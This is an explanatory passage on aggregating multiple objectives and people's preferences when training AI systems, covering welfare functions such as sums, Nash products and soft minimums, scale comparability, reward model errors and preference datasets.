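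The best argument for keeping objectives separate is that it makes the choice between them visible and easier to revise. In an online discussion, Vamplew suggests making each of several ethical frameworks an objective and having the agent seek the best compromise when they conflict. But determining which compromise is best requires a function over the frameworks. People must still choose that function, though the proposal gives them better information for the choice and lets them change it without retraining.

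**Scores may not be comparable between people.** If Cleo reports her utilities on a scale ten times as large, the sum and the Gini function now both select Cautious. The product still selects Middle, because multiplying one person's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten. Vamplew and colleagues cite this as an advantage of Nash welfare. But the product still depends on where each person's zero lies. If Cleo lowered all her original scores by 0.4, because she considered anything below that level worthless, the product would also select Cautious.

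Reward models don't provide a common scale either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the ranking of their scores, because reward models learn only from comparisons. This may discard useful information, since in the usual statistical model of such comparisons, a score gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, and they can choose very consistently even when the choice matters little to them.

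One reply is to score each person's worst policy 0 and their best 1, as the analysts did for each attribute of the airport. Nobody can then gain influence by exaggerating the scale. However, a person who barely cares gets as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. Equal influence may be fair, as it is in an election, but choosing it is a moral decision rather than a measurement of people's utilities.

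**Errors in each reward model.** Suppose the harmlessness model in the two-response example wrongly gives the first response a score of 1 instead of 0. The probability of that response rises from 0.69 to 0.80, and true harmlessness falls from 0.31 to 0.20. A larger β would limit the damage, but the policy would also learn less from the correct scores. Averaging several reward models for the same quality can also help because their independent errors partly cancel, though this does not remove errors they share, such as a bias toward long answers.

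Functions that protect the worst-off person are more vulnerable to some errors than a sum is, because they give extra weight to a score that is wrongly low. Montero and colleagues tested the equivalent problem, with criteria in place of people, by corrupting one criterion's labels so that they carried no information. A strict minimum gave this criterion 2.10 times an equal share of the weight. The soft minimum reduced that to 1.19 times, so a milder function partly fixes the problem.

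For people, the errors will probably be largest where there is least data. Vamplew and colleagues point to PRISM, a feedback dataset that records who gave each rating and how important they consider qualities such as factuality and safety. It would allow separate utility functions for different people, but it is entirely in English and comes from online workers. Vamplew and colleagues also warned that most algorithms could efficiently handle only two to four objectives, whereas one standard theory of human values lists ten. Montero and colleagues have since trained single models on up to 17 rewards, which is enough to cover those ten values but far too few to give each user an objective.
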